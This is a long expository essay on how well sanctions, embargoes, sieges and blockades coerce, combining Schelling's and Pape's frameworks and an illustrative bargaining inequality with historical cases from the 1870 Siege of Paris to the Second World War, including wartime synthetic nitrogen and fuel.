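# How well embargoes, sanctions, sieges and blockades work as coercion

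## What coercion by withholding resources is

Resource denial means withholding or blocking goods, money or services that another party needs. Since antiquity, governments and armies have starved out walled towns, closed ports, refused to sell oil or grain, and frozen bank accounts. Sometimes they only want to weaken an enemy. Often they want to change a decision, for example to make the other side withdraw an army or give up a weapons programme, and the denial is then an attempt at coercion. Such attempts are common. *International Economic Sanctions* (Iacoviello, 2025) counts more than 500 sanctions cases active in 2023, far more than in the years after the Second World War. Scholars have argued for decades about how often these attempts succeed, partly because people use the same words for different things.

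### Sanctions, embargoes, blockades and sieges

The party that imposes a denial is the sender, and the party whose behaviour the sender wants to change is the target. Sanctions are legal limits on trade, finance or travel that a sender imposes for a political end. Legislatures and ministries write them; customs officers, banks and courts carry them out. An embargo is a ban on selling to a target or buying from it, and it may cover one good, such as oil, or all trade. (Some writers, Iacoviello among them, keep the word for a complete ban.)

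A blockade is the use of armed force to stop traffic to or from a coast or territory. Heintschel von Heinegg (2015), in *Blockade*, adds that it applies to the ships and aircraft of all nations, including neutrals, and that it is always a method of warfare. Since the Paris Declaration of 1856, the law has also required a blockade to be effective, so a government must keep a force there that prevents access, not just announce that the coast is closed. A blockade is the only lawful method of war that allows a government to stop the enemy's exports as well as its imports.

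A siege is the encirclement of a town or area so that people and supplies cannot pass. International humanitarian law does not define the term, as the International Committee of the Red Cross notes in *The protection of the civilian population during sieges*. It does prohibit starving civilians as a method of warfare, and it requires both sides to let civilians leave.

These tools differ mainly in who enforces them and by what means. Under Article 41 of the United Nations Charter, the Security Council may interrupt economic relations and communications by measures "not involving the use of armed force". Article 42 covers action by air, sea or land forces where those measures are inadequate, and lists blockade as an example. In *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, the economic historians Broadberry and Harrison (2025) draw the same distinction between peacetime limits that civil authorities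 enforce and an armed attack on an economy.

In practice, sanctions and blockades overlap. When the United States began a naval blockade of Iran in April 2026, Good Authority's *Yes, Iran has options, despite the U.S. blockade* (2026) suggested thinking of a blockade as one way of enforcing sanctions, stricter at sea than enforcement through paperwork and much more expensive.

### Coercion, brute force and concessions

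Whether an embargo, sanction, siege or blockade is coercion depends on how it is supposed to work. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted "taking what you want" with "making someone give it to you". Taking relies on brute force to overcome the enemy's strength, regardless of what the enemy wants. Coercion works through the target's choice, by threatening or causing a loss that the target can avoid by complying.

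A siege can work by brute force or by coercion. If the besiegers wait until the garrison is too weak to defend the wall and then take the town, they have used brute force. If the commander surrenders with a month's bread still in store, because holding out isn't worth another month of hunger, they have coerced him. The people inside may suffer similarly in both cases.

Blockades have the same ambiguity, and the governments behind them have seldom tried to resolve it. Schelling remarked that it was never quite clear whether the blockades of the Confederacy and of the Central Powers were meant to make war unendurable for the people or just to weaken the armies. The governments didn't need to choose, because both purposes were considered legitimate.

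Whether a denial of resources worked depends on its purpose. *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (Pape, 1997) sorts economic pressure by purpose and gives each purpose its own measure. Economic sanctions aim at political change, and the target's loss of national income measures the pressure they apply. Economic warfare aims to shrink the enemy's military strength, so the measure is military production. A strategic embargo, a narrower version of economic warfare, keeps critical goods from an adversary to slow its military progress. Pape does not consider it coercive, because it does not depend on anything the target does.

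Coercion works when it wins a concession, meaning a change in policy that the target would not have made without the pressure. Pape credits a concession to sanctions only if the target gave way on a significant part of the demand, it did so after the sanctions were threatened or imposed, and there is no more credible explanation, such as an invasion. He does not count token gestures, such as Egypt's in 1956, when President Gamal Abdel Nasser rejected international control of the Suez Canal but let foreign ships use their own pilots under an Egyptian pilot's final authority. Pape also judges that the Allied blockade of Germany in the First World War contributed to Germany's military defeat but failed to coerce its government.

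Not everyone accepts so narrow a standard. The political scientist David Baldwin, whose *Economic Statecraft* (1985) is Pape's main foil here, argued that senders also use sanctions to punish, to rally voters at home and to show resolve to third parties, and that making a target pay for non-compliance is already a partial success. As a description of why governments impose sanctions this is surely right. As a measure of coercion it is useless, for the reason Pape gives: if imposing the penalty counts as success, no sanction can ever fail. Disapproval, punishment and economic damage may all be worth something to a sender. They are not concessions, and the choice of standard matters a great deal to the totals, since Pape accepted only 5 of the 40 successes that an earlier study had found among 115 cases. (His own third test is a severe one. Where the target gave way soon after a military threat,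 he credits force unless its leaders said otherwise at the time.)

### From a cut in supply to a decision

Denying resources produces a concession only if four things happen in sequence: the coercer cuts supply, the loss causes harm, the harm reaches the people who decide, and those people expect relief if they yield.

Supply often falls by less than the sender intended. Leakage is the share of the denied good, or of its value, that still gets through by smuggling, third parties or gaps in the rules. A third state that supplies or trades with the target, weakening the pressure, is called a black knight. Some do it out of friendship and many do it for money, because a ban opens a gap between prices inside and outside the target, and anyone who can get goods across the border can profit from the difference. Geography also affects leakage. Iran depends on the Strait of Hormuz, but Good Authority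 pointed out that it also has seven land neighbours and a sea route across the Caspian to Russia and Kazakhstan.

Even a real cut in supply may not hurt the target much. The target can respond by substitution, which means finding another supplier, switching to another material or simply using less. If it sees the denial coming, it can also stockpile, diversify its suppliers or build up domestic production beforehand, which is called anticipatory hardening. Broadberry and Harrison found such countermeasures throughout three centuries of cases. They also point out that countermeasures are expensive, even though they reduce the harm. A denial can therefore drain a target's resources for years without bringing it close to a concession.

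Coercion also depends on who suffers. Schelling's example is the bombing of London in 1940. Londoners felt pain and terror, but for Churchill and his government the bombs were a source of inefficiency because they made people late for work, and a few casualties were not going to change the government's decisions. Hunger and unemployment can likewise hurt a population without changing its rulers' decisions. Pape observes that even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden onto opponents and groups without a vote. Broadberry and Harrison describe how national losses can reach the rulers, by leaving a regime short of the resources it uses to buy off rivals and repress dissent, but this does not happen automatically.

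The last link is the expectation of relief, which senders neglect most often. In Schelling's account, the pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour, and the victim may also need assurance about what the sender does not want. A government has no reason to comply, and good reason to adapt, if it expects the sanctions to stay whatever it does or expects each concession to bring a new demand. Iacoviello gives the American limits on China's access to advanced chip-making technology as a current example, since hardly anyone expects Washington to lift them in response to a change in Chinese policy. Those limits are therefore closer to a strategic embargo than to coercion.

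### An illustrative inequality

The four links can go into one line of arithmetic. It is an illustration, with invented numbers, and nobody has estimated it from data. The target yields if

p · w · (1 − l) · D · T > S + R

D is the yearly loss that a perfect cutoff would cause, and l is the share leaked or substituted, so (1 − l) · D is the actual yearly loss. T is how many more years the rulers expect the denial to last. The weight w measures how much of the national loss the rulers feel as their own. On the right, S is the value they put on the disputed policy, and R is the harm from inviting further demands.

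The factor p is the chance that yielding brings relief. If the rulers hold out, they bear the whole loss. If they yield, they give up S + R and still bear the loss with probability 1 − p. Yielding therefore reduces their expected loss by only the fraction p, which is why the factor is included.

Suppose a perfect cutoff would cost 10% of GDP a year and the stakes, S + R, are worth 8% of one year's GDP to the rulers. The left side is also measured as a share of one year's GDP.

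| Case | p | w | l | T (years) | Left side | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky cutoff | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | resists |
| Perfect cutoff | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 15 | yields |
| Perfect cutoff, sheltered rulers | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 4.5 | resists |
| Some leakage, some shelter | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 7.35 | resists |
| Perfect cutoff, relief doubtful | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 7.5 | resists |
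| Perfect cutoff, soon over | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 7.5 | resists |

In the second row, sealing the leaks turns a failure into a success, which is the usual argument for tighter enforcement. In the third row, nothing leaks and the target still resists, because the rulers feel less than a third of the loss. The fourth row is perhaps the most realistic. Either leakage of 30% or a weight of 0.7 alone would leave the left side at 10.5, and the target would yield, but with both, it resists. Because the terms multiply, a denial that is fairly effective at every step can still fail.

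The inequality counts only future losses, so rulers who can see that it holds should give way at the threat, before the losses begin. Rulers who have already endured a year of sanctions have probably concluded that it does not hold. Good Authority applied this argument to Iran in April 2026, saying that any concessions should come soon. The same reasoning explains the selection effect, which distorts the count of imposed sanctions because easy cases end at the threat and are never included.

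### Patience, and what the arithmetic leaves out

Without its extra terms, this is the standard model of sanctions, in which the target gets a fixed benefit from its policy and gives way if the penalty is larger. Kustra (2022) objects that the target in such models passively accepts its punishment. The objection applies here too, because real governments try to change l and w from the first day by finding new suppliers and choosing who bears the shortages.

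The sender is missing from this account. It loses trade, money and sometimes ships by denying resources to the target, and T depends on how long it will accept these losses. *Sanctions* (Eaton and Engers, 1992) models this problem by giving each side a "toughness", which combines its patience with how much it suffers from the sanctions. In the model, the two sides' relative toughness determines how much the target concedes.

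Eaton and Engers (1990) set out the mechanics in a working paper. The target chooses a level of compliance, a, between 0 and 1, and the sender chooses whether to impose sanctions that hurt both. If they play once and move simultaneously, the sender gets nothing, because the target knows that punishing it hurts the sender too and gains the sender nothing. The threat becomes credible when the two take turns indefinitely and the sender can commit, even for a very short time, to sanctions that apply only if compliance falls below a stated threshold. The threat alone can then extract concessions. Sanctions that do not depend on what the target does (the case of p = 0), which Eaton and Engers call "purely spiteful", produce no compliance.

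In their worked example the sanctions cost the target F_T − C_T·a and the sender F_S + C_S·a per period. When moves follow each other quickly, compliance settles at about

a* = (αF_T − F_S) / (αC_T + C_S)

where α is the target's discount rate (its impatience) divided by the sender's. Put F_T at 1 and the other three costs at 0.5. If the two are equally patient, the target goes halfway. If the target is twice as impatient as the sender, it complies fully, and if the sender is twice as impatient as the target, it gets nothing. The physical damage is the same in all three cases.

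In the model, patience sets the size of a concession that the target may make before any sanctions begin, and neither side has to outlast the other. Iacoviello's summary, that sanctions succeed only when the sender can bear the costs for longer than the target can resist, makes the model sound a little too much like a siege.

A target's patience can help or hurt it, depending on the demand. If the demand is for continuing compliance, such as yearly debt payments, a patient target does better because it will accept some pain now for easier terms later. If the demand is for a single irreversible act, such as ceding territory, a patient target is more easily coerced by the prospect of endless sanctions because it gives more weight to the harm they would do in future years. The inequality applies only to demands of the second kind.

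The best-known result in Eaton and Engers's paper is that milder sanctions sometimes extract more than harsh ones. When sanctions are very harmful, the target would comply with slightly smaller demands too. A sender who knows this has less reason to punish small shortfalls, so it accepts less. Policymakers probably should not rely much on this result, because it depends on an equilibrium that Eaton and Engers found disappears if the game has a known last round, however distant.

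Their model assumes that each side knows the other's costs and patience, but real governments have to guess. Clausewitz warned that hardship will not coerce an enemy who thinks it transient, and T in the inequality is a belief about how long the hardship will last. If the sender plans for three years and the target expects eighteen months, then on the numbers above the sender has good reason to start and the target has good reason to wait. The target may also be able to fight instead of yielding or enduring. Broadberry and Harrison note that a threat of sanctions can be so effective that the target sees a danger to its existence and responds with violence.

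S, the rulers' stake in refusing, can also rise under pressure. Pape argues that nationalism makes even weak states willing to bear considerable punishment rather than bend to foreigners, so a demand can become harder to accept *because* a foreign power is pressing it. If S grows as fast as the loss does, extra pressure never closes the gap between them.

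## Sieges, trade bans and the blockade of Germany, to 1919

Besieged towns often surrendered because the besieging army controlled nearly everything that could make a hungry town give in. It surrounded the walls and let little food in, so the town had to live on its stores. The people who could surrender the town were inside it, and the besiegers could promise them food as soon as they opened the gates. If they refused, the same army could storm the town.

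German armies encircled Paris on 19 September 1870, during the Franco-Prussian War, with some two million people inside. By mid-November the ration was 100 grams of fresh meat a day, and Atlas Obscura's *During an 1870 Siege, Trapped Parisians Dined on Rat, Cat, and Elephant* reports that "meat" by then included horse and salt fish. The government rationed nothing else until the very end of the siege, in January, when it limited adults to 300 grams of bread a day. According to *Siege of Paris (1870–1871)*, officials also did nothing to stop hoarding, so wealthier households lived on food they had stored beforehand, while infant mortality soared for lack of fresh milk.

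That month the Germans shelled the city and the French armies in the provinces lost battle after battle. According to RallyPoint's *The Siege of Paris during the Franco Prussian War*, food was nearly exhausted when the foreign minister, Jules Favre, went to Versailles to discuss terms. Paris surrendered on 28 January 1871. The government gave up while there was still a little bread, so this was coercion in Schelling's sense. The defeats in the provinces contributed as well as hunger, because a garrison can live on short rations for as long as it expects a relieving army, and by late January nobody could expect one. Léon Gambetta, the minister who had left by balloon to raise the provincial armies, wanted to fight on. That may be partly because he no longer depended on the city's bread, but he had been warlike before he left, so his case is weak evidence for the effect of hunger.

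### Napoleon's Continental System

Closing off a country is much harder. After Trafalgar, Napoleon had no fleet that could shut British ports, so in November 1806 he began shutting European ports to British goods. By the end of 1807 nearly the whole Continent had joined, much of it under compulsion. He planned to ruin Britain by stopping it from selling, not by starving it. In 1809 and 1810, when British harvests were poor and France had plenty of food, he authorised food exports to Britain in return for gold. O'Rourke (2005), in *The worldwide economic impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, points out that this made sense only if Britain needed trade surpluses to pay for its war, and that Britain could also borrow.

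Smugglers went to work on every coast. Britain seized Heligoland, a small island off north-west Germany, in 1807, and American Foreign Relations' *The Continental System* traces goods from there to Leipzig, Frankfurt, Basel and Strasbourg. Gothenburg served the Baltic and Malta the Mediterranean. Heckscher (1918), in *The Continental System*, describes armed bands taking sugar on horses and donkeys through Bosnia, Serbia and Hungary to Vienna. Outside Hamburg, carts that were supposed to carry sand for road repairs carried raw sugar under an inch of sand. When customs officers put a stop to that, a nearby suburb began to hold a surprising number of funerals, until the officers looked inside a hearse and found sugar, coffee, vanilla and indigo. (The story comes from Bourrienne, a French official in Hamburg from whom Napoleon later meant to recover two million francs in bribes, so it may have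 improved in the telling.)

Smugglers' fees are more useful evidence than the anecdotes. In Strasbourg the best "insurers" of contraband charged 40 to 50%. In 1809 it usually cost about 30% to get goods across the French frontier, and only 6 to 8% to get them across a new customs line through western Germany. If smugglers will get goods past a ban for 30%, the ban works much like a 30% tariff. The goods still arrive, but buyers pay more and sellers sell somewhat less.

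In 1810 Napoleon more or less accepted the leaks in his ban on British trade, and profited from them. He let colonial goods in at very high duties, issued licences for trade, and demanded a share of what his officials had taken. The French consul at Königsberg, who reportedly made 800,000 francs by releasing fourteen British ships, paid 500,000 francs into the Emperor's privy purse.

Heckscher thought smuggling made the decrees impossible to enforce. O'Rourke tests that view with prices, because smuggled goods are missing from trade statistics but still affect what buyers pay. Import prices rose well above normal, which indicates that the blockades did restrict trade. Relative to textiles, wheat in Britain was 77% more expensive in 1807–12 than before the wars, and sugar in the Netherlands was 577% more expensive.

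The restrictions did hurt Britain, the target, but they hurt France, the sender, more. O'Rourke estimates that in 1807–14 they raised the price of imports relative to exports by about 12% in Britain and 61% in France. In a simple model of each economy, that cost Britain 1.7 to 1.8% of its income a year and France 3 to 4%. The estimates cover all the wartime restrictions together, so the Royal Navy caused part of France's loss.

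Britain could find other suppliers and markets because it controlled the sea. When the Baltic closed in 1808, importers switched to American timber. Latin America's share of British manufactured exports rose from 3.3% in 1804–6 to 6.3% in 1814–16. The historian François Crouzet argued that the Continental System did real damage to British industry while Napoleon enforced it properly, from mid-1807 to mid-1808 and again from spring 1810 to the winter of 1812. Neither period was long enough to make Britain seek peace, and an average loss of under 2% a year was never likely to do so in a war the British government thought it must not lose. Russia broke with the System at the end of 1810. Napoleon invaded in 1812, partly to force it back in, but his army collapsed and so did the blockade.

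The Continental System's most famous product is beet sugar. Chemists had known since 1747 that beets contain the same sugar as cane, but nobody could make money from it while cane sugar was cheap. By 1812 sugar cost about 12 francs a kilo in Paris, against 2 francs or less in London. Napoleon's government ordered farmers to plant 32,000 hectares of beet and issued 334 factory licences. Heckscher found that manufacturers used only 158 of the licences, and that output in 1813 was 1.1 million kilos, though the minister had promised nearly 3.5 million. None of the factories survived the return of cane sugar in 1814. The industry recovered in the late 1820s behind a high duty on colonial sugar, and according to the cookery library ckbk, beet outsold cane in the 1880s.

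Heckscher called necessity "the nurse of invention" rather than its mother. A blockade gives a process that already works in the laboratory a few years without competition, but where no such process exists, it may not produce one. France found no substitute for raw cotton. In most years cotton cost about twice as much in Leipzig as in London, and even more in Paris. French cotton mills had multiplied under the ban on British cloth, but in 1813 they were short of cotton. When the frontiers opened in 1814, almost all the leading manufacturers went bankrupt.

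### Two American embargoes

Thomas Jefferson's embargo was evaded far less than Napoleon's but failed faster. Britain, at war with France, was seizing American ships and forcing sailors into its navy. In December 1807 Congress responded by forbidding American ships to sail to foreign ports, to keep them out of British hands and to punish Britain. Irwin (2005) judges in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* that smuggling was minor until the last months. American merchandise exports fell from $48.7 million to $9.4 million in a year.

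Irwin works out the cost to the United States from prices. Goods that Americans normally exported fell by 27% at home, and imported goods rose by a third. At those prices, the imports of 1807 would have been worth $113 million, and the exports and shipping services that paid for them only $66 million. Losing all that trade would therefore have cost about $47 million. Some imports still arrived in 1808, so Irwin deducts $7.7 million in customs revenue and $1.5 million in transfers from abroad, then another $4.6 million because producers and consumers could partly switch to other goods. That leaves $33 million, or 4.9% of gross national product. Irwin's other assumptions about switching give 4.2 to 5.5%. (An earlier draft, Irwin (2001), had put the cost at 8%.)

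Britain conceded nothing while the embargo lasted, although the embargo hurt its economy. In the embargo's last two months, cotton cost 293% more in Liverpool than in Charleston, up from 27.5% more in 1807. The economist Jeffrey Frankel, whose estimates O'Rourke reports, found that the terms of trade (what a country's exports will buy in imports) worsened by 42 to 50% for Britain and by about 32% for the United States. The British government cared more about cutting off French trade than about these losses.

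American voters and merchants gave way first. The House of Representatives had passed the embargo by 82 votes to 45. In February 1809 an attempt to keep it failed by 33 to 82, and support among New England members had dropped from 19 votes to one. Congress repealed it the next month. A milder American ban on British imports in 1811 may have achieved more, because it coincided with a slump in Britain. According to Irwin, it apparently contributed to Britain's decision in June 1812 to lift some of its measures against American shipping. The United States declared war over those measures the same month.

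In 1861 the Confederacy tried to coerce Britain by withholding cotton. Its congress never passed an embargo, but planters, merchants and local committees held back the crop. Britain bought about three-quarters of its raw cotton from the American South, and Southerners expected it to recognise the Confederacy and break the Union's naval blockade rather than let its mills stop. The timing was poor, because the harvests of 1859 and 1860 had been enormous and Lancashire had large stocks of raw cotton and unsold cloth. Serious shortage came only in 1862, when hundreds of thousands of people in the mill districts needed relief. By then high prices had made it worthwhile to ship much more cotton from India and, increasingly, Egypt.

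Britain never recognised the Confederacy. By 1862 the South could not have relieved Britain's cotton shortage anyway, because the Union navy was stopping most of the cotton that planters now wanted to sell.

### The blockade of Germany

The British naval historian Julian Corbett warned in *Some Principles of Maritime Strategy* (1911) that naval pressure alone works only by exhausting the enemy. He argued that it is slow and annoys neutrals and the blockader's own merchants so much that the blockader is tempted to accept an indecisive peace. Three years later Britain began a blockade of Germany that lasted almost five years.

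The legal obstacle was the law of contraband, goods that a navy may seize from neutral ships because they are bound for an enemy. The Declaration of London of 1909, which Britain signed but never ratified, treated food as conditional contraband, which a navy could seize only if it was going to the enemy's government or armed forces. Britain gradually abandoned this distinction during the first months of the war. In March 1915, in reprisal for Germany's submarine campaign, it announced that it would stop all goods travelling to or from Germany.

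Most of the remaining traffic went through neutral neighbours, above all the Netherlands and Scandinavia. Britain could not blockade them openly without making enemies, so it made their supplies depend on their limiting trade with Germany. Dutch merchants set up the Netherlands Overseas Trust, which guaranteed that the goods it imported would not go on to Germany. Britain also limited neutrals to roughly their pre-war imports and refused coal to uncooperative shipowners. Danish and Dutch farmers still sold Germany their own butter and meat, but they needed imported fodder. Those imports dwindled after the United States joined the war in 1917 and restricted exports to neutrals.

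Before the war, Germany imported a quarter of its food, as well as chemical fertiliser. At the worst point, in 1917, the official ration in many cities provided only about 1,000 calories a day. Most people ate more than the ration by buying on the black market or going out to farms, so the ration makes the hunger look worse than it was, especially for people with money.

The number of deaths is still disputed. *War, Blockades, and Hunger* (Cox, 2013) quotes a German claim of January 1919, from the *Frankfurter Zeitung*, that 763,000 civilians died. Leo Grebler and Wilhelm Winkler, in a 1940 study of the war's costs, put civilian deaths from the war at 424,000 and counted some 200,000 influenza deaths separately. Doctors seldom recorded hunger as the cause when a malnourished patient died of tuberculosis or pneumonia. Estimates therefore start from the rise in civilian deaths above the peacetime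 level, and researchers must decide how much of it to attribute to lack of food and how much to influenza, cold or overwork. Not all hunger deaths can be attributed to the blockade, since Germany also grew less food.

Cox uses children's heights and weights instead of death statistics. School doctors and teachers measured German pupils from 1914 to 1924, and their records contain 590,088 observations, though the figures for 1915 are missing. After allowing for age, sex, place and social class, Cox found that children were on average 1.8 cm shorter in 1918 and 0.57 kg lighter in 1919 than in 1914. Working-class children lost the most, but they also recovered first once the blockade ended and foreign aid arrived, and regained their pre-war weight by 1921.

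This is much better evidence than diaries, which mostly came from the well-off, and it makes it very hard to dismiss German complaints as propaganda. But it doesn't show how much of the blame belongs to the Royal Navy and how much to the German government, which managed food badly. Officials capped grain and potato prices, so farmers fed these crops to pigs, which were more profitable. In 1915 the authorities had millions of pigs slaughtered to save the potatoes. The army took men and horses from the farms, and explosives factories took most of the nitrogen, including the new synthetic kind, that would have gone into fertiliser. Then blight ruined about half the potato crop of 1916, and the following months became known as the turnip winter.

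Britain imported well over half its food, a far larger share than Germany, but fed its people better. In February 1917 German submarines began sinking merchant ships around Britain without warning. The German naval staff had calculated that losses of 600,000 tons a month would force Britain to make peace within five months. In April the submarines sank more than 800,000 tons, but Britain did not ask for terms. The navy organised merchant ships into convoys, farmers ploughed up pasture for grain and potatoes, millers turned more of each grain into flour, and officials cut bulkier imports to leave cargo space for food.

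The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Economics of the Wartime Shortage* (1963) that no single good is indispensable, because every good has many uses and some of them matter very little. Wheat makes bread, but people also fed grain to animals, brewed with it and threw away the bran. In a shortage, a government can cut the least important uses first and move land, labour and ships into replacing the rest of the lost supply. On this view, a blockade of one good spreads the loss across the whole economy, and a country is in danger only when it has nothing left that it can spare.

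That seems right, but it assumes a large economy and competent officials. Paris had no pasture to plough in January 1871. Germany had the land but was already giving most of its spare resources to the army.

Historians disagree about how much hunger contributed to Germany's defeat. Niall Ferguson, whom Cox quotes, considers the belief that Germany was starved into defeat "almost certainly wrong". Avner Offer, in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation* (1989), also doubts the stories of mass starvation, but he gives food a central place in explaining the defeat because Germany ran short of bread, fats and meat while it still had shells. Lance Davis and Stanley Engerman, in *Naval Blockades in Peace and War* (2006), treat the blockade as one cause among several.

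The order of events weakens the strongest claims for the blockade. In spring 1918, after more than three years of blockade, the German army could still launch an offensive that came close to splitting the Allied line. Its commanders asked for an armistice that autumn, after the offensive had failed, American troops had arrived in large numbers and the Allies had driven the Germans back for weeks. Hunger had weakened the home front and probably the soldiers' will to fight. But in the hungriest winter, that of 1916–17, Germany's rulers chose unrestricted submarine warfare over offering terms the Allies would accept, and that choice brought the United States into the war.

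The blockade looks most like coercion after the fighting stopped. The armistice of November 1918 left it in force, and Cox (2019), in *Hunger in War and Peace*, singles out the next eight months as especially hard for civilians. The Allies agreed to large food deliveries only in March 1919, after Germany had undertaken to pay in gold and hand over its merchant ships. They lifted the blockade on 12 July, once Germany had ratified the Treaty of Versailles. The Allies had tied relief to a specific demand, and Germany met it. Pape's test for crediting economic pressure would still exclude the case, because in June the Allies had also threatened to invade if the German government refused to sign, and Germany no longer had an army that could stop them.

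## Synthetic materials and preparation for blockade, 1909–1945

The blockade of Germany left civilians hungry and cut off the main raw material for explosives within five months, but the army never ran out of explosives. In 1914 armies made high explosive with nitric acid, which they produced from sodium nitrate mined in Chile. *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)* (Travis, 2015) quotes a German estimate that Chile supplied 116,000 of the 222,500 tons of nitrogen Germany used in 1913, most of it as fertiliser. The chemist Wilhelm Ostwald had warned in 1903 that a power able to close Chile's few harbours would leave its enemy almost incapable of fighting. In December 1914 the Royal Navy destroyed a German squadron off the Falkland Islands, after which Germany got no more nitrate directly from Chile.

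### Ammonia from air

Nearly four-fifths of the air is nitrogen, but its atoms cling together in pairs and react with very little. Fritz Haber, a chemist at Karlsruhe, combined it with hydrogen to make ammonia:

N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃

The reaction that forms ammonia gives off heat, so at high temperatures the ammonia breaks up again, and at low temperatures hardly any forms. High pressure helps because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two, and a catalyst speeds it up. Haber and his assistant Robert Le Rossignol worked at about 200 atmospheres. They cooled the gas to draw off the ammonia and sent the rest round again, so it didn't matter much that each pass converted only a few per cent. In July 1909 they showed the apparatus to the chemical company BASF.

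BASF needed four years to scale up Haber's ammonia process to a factory. Haber's best catalyst was osmium, and the 100 grams the company bought were probably most of the world's supply. Alwin Mittasch ran more than 2,000 tests before settling on iron with a small additive. Hot hydrogen also seeped into the steel reaction vessels and made them brittle, so they burst. In 1911 Carl Bosch solved this with a soft iron lining and an outer wall with small holes that let the hydrogen escape. The plant at Oppau opened in September 1913 and made 20 tons of ammonia a day. That year the Haber–Bosch process supplied less than 2% of Germany's nitrogen.

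Explosives needed nitric acid, so Germany also had to burn ammonia on an industrial scale. Ostwald's process for doing this used a platinum catalyst, and platinum came largely from Russia. BASF's chemists found a substitute made of iron and bismuth, the government put up six million marks, and the company was making concentrated acid by May 1915. Until then the army relied on stocks, including more than 20,000 tons of nitrate that the Belgians had abandoned at Antwerp. A second, larger ammonia plant, at Leuna in central Germany, made its first delivery eleven months after construction began. By the end of the war the two plants were making 650 tons a day, or about 195,000 tons of nitrogen a year, two-thirds more than Chile had sold Germany in 1913.

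Germany got fixed nitrogen during the First World War from the older cyanamide process as well as from Haber–Bosch, which usually gets all the credit. Factories heated calcium carbide in nitrogen to make cyanamide, which they could turn into ammonia. The process used a lot of electricity, but German firms already knew how to run it, and they raised output about twentyfold during the war, to a rate of nearly 600,000 tons a year. Travis notes that Hoechst, which relied heavily on cyanamide, was making 375 tons of nitric acid a day by 1918, compared with 140 at BASF.

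The chemists replaced the lost nitrate for the army but not for the farms, and the harvests suffered for it.

### Motor fuel from coal

Germany had little oil but a great deal of coal. Coal contains much less hydrogen than petrol, so converting it to petrol requires adding hydrogen. Friedrich Bergius's process, hydrogenation, turns coal or tar into liquid by reacting it directly with hydrogen at 200 to 700 atmospheres and 400 to 600°C. Franz Fischer and Hans Tropsch instead used steam to break coal down into carbon monoxide and hydrogen, then passed the mixture over a catalyst at about 200°C and far lower pressure to build new molecules. Hydrogenation could yield aviation petrol, while Fischer–Tropsch plants made good diesel oil, wax and rather poor petrol. South Africa later based an industry on the Fischer–Tropsch process.

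Krammer (1978), in *Fueling the Third Reich*, traces this work to ammonia production, from which German firms had learned to make cheap hydrogen from coal, run plants at high pressure and use catalysts. IG Farben, the combine that had absorbed BASF, built its first hydrogenation plant at Leuna.

Imported fuel was several times cheaper than synthetic fuel, so the German state protected domestic producers. A 1934 contract guaranteed IG Farben prices and a market for ten years. By December 1936 the duty on imported petrol had reached 271 marks a ton, or about 27 pfennigs a kilogram. According to a BIOS report, a German specialist told British investigators after the war that making oil cost 24 to 25 pfennigs a kilogram by hydrogenation and 32 by Fischer–Tropsch. If those figures are roughly right for the 1930s, the duty alone was more than the cost of making oil by hydrogenation, though not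 by Fischer–Tropsch.

In 1936 Hermann Göring promised complete independence from foreign fuel within eighteen months. His programme of ten new hydrogenation plants, costing 1,150 million marks, soon ran short of steel, labour and private capital. Synthetic output nearly doubled between 1936 and 1939, but when the war began, even by the most optimistic official estimate, Germany had enough motor fuel for 5.2 months and enough diesel for 3.2. Romania, which joined the Axis in 1940, made up much of the shortfall. By 1943, according to Petroleum's *Synthetic Fuels in Germany* (1946), hydrogenation supplied 3.1 million of Germany's 6.2 million tons of oil, and Fischer–Tropsch less than 0.4 million.

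Making fuel from coal had reduced Germany's dependence on tankers, but left it dependent on a handful of very large factories. Stranges counts twelve hydrogenation and nine Fischer–Tropsch plants by the end of the war in *Germany's Synthetic Fuel Industry 1927-45*. Allied bombers began a sustained attack on them in May 1944. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, whose staff searched German factories and files in 1945, reported that synthetic fuel output fell from 316,000 tons a month before the attacks to 107,000 in June and 17,000 in September. Aviation petrol fell from 175,000 tons in April to 5,000 in September (summaries reprinted in *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys*, Air University Press, 1987).

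Bombers had tried the same thing against ball-bearing plants in 1943 and failed. The Germans moved the machines into scattered workshops, used up stocks and redesigned equipment, and the bombers stayed away for four months after their heaviest losses. The Germans could not scatter a hydrogenation plant in this way, and this time the bombers kept returning. Repair crews had Leuna partly working about ten days after the first raid, and restarted it repeatedly. It took 22 raids and more than 18,000 tons of bombs to hold the plant to an average of 9% of capacity.

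The damage also spread well beyond fuel, because the plants shared their gases. Synthetic nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons a month to 20,000. The largest synthetic rubber plant stopped because its hydrogen came from Leuna. Officials took nitrogen from farmers first, as Olson's argument about the least important uses would predict, but by the end of 1944 farmers had none left to take. Munitions factories mixed rock salt into the explosive in shells to make it go further.

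Krammer argues instead that the raids destroyed only 13% of productive capacity and that the main problem was getting fuel to the front. Transport did collapse, but capacity is a poor measure of the damage, because a plant that engineers can repair in ten days still counts as capacity while it makes nothing. The monthly output figures are hard to reconcile with Krammer's account.

### American synthetic rubber

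The United States had more oil than any other country but almost no rubber. In early 1942 Japan overran South-East Asia, which had grown more than 95% of the world's natural rubber, according to American Affairs. A tank needed about a ton of rubber. Japan wanted the region's raw materials for itself, and the American shortage was a side effect rather than an attempt to coerce Washington.

German chemists had already solved the main problem with Buna-S, which linked two fairly simple chemicals, butadiene and styrene, into long elastic chains. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) describes the American government's standard rubber, GR-S, as its equivalent. In August 1940, before the cutoff, chemical, oil and rubber companies brought preliminary plant designs to a government defence committee, according to the Library of Congress guide *Technical Reports and Standards*. After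 Pearl Harbor, the companies shared patents and the government paid for the factories. At Institute, West Virginia, builders started on the rubber units in August 1942, and the plant shipped its first rubber the following March.

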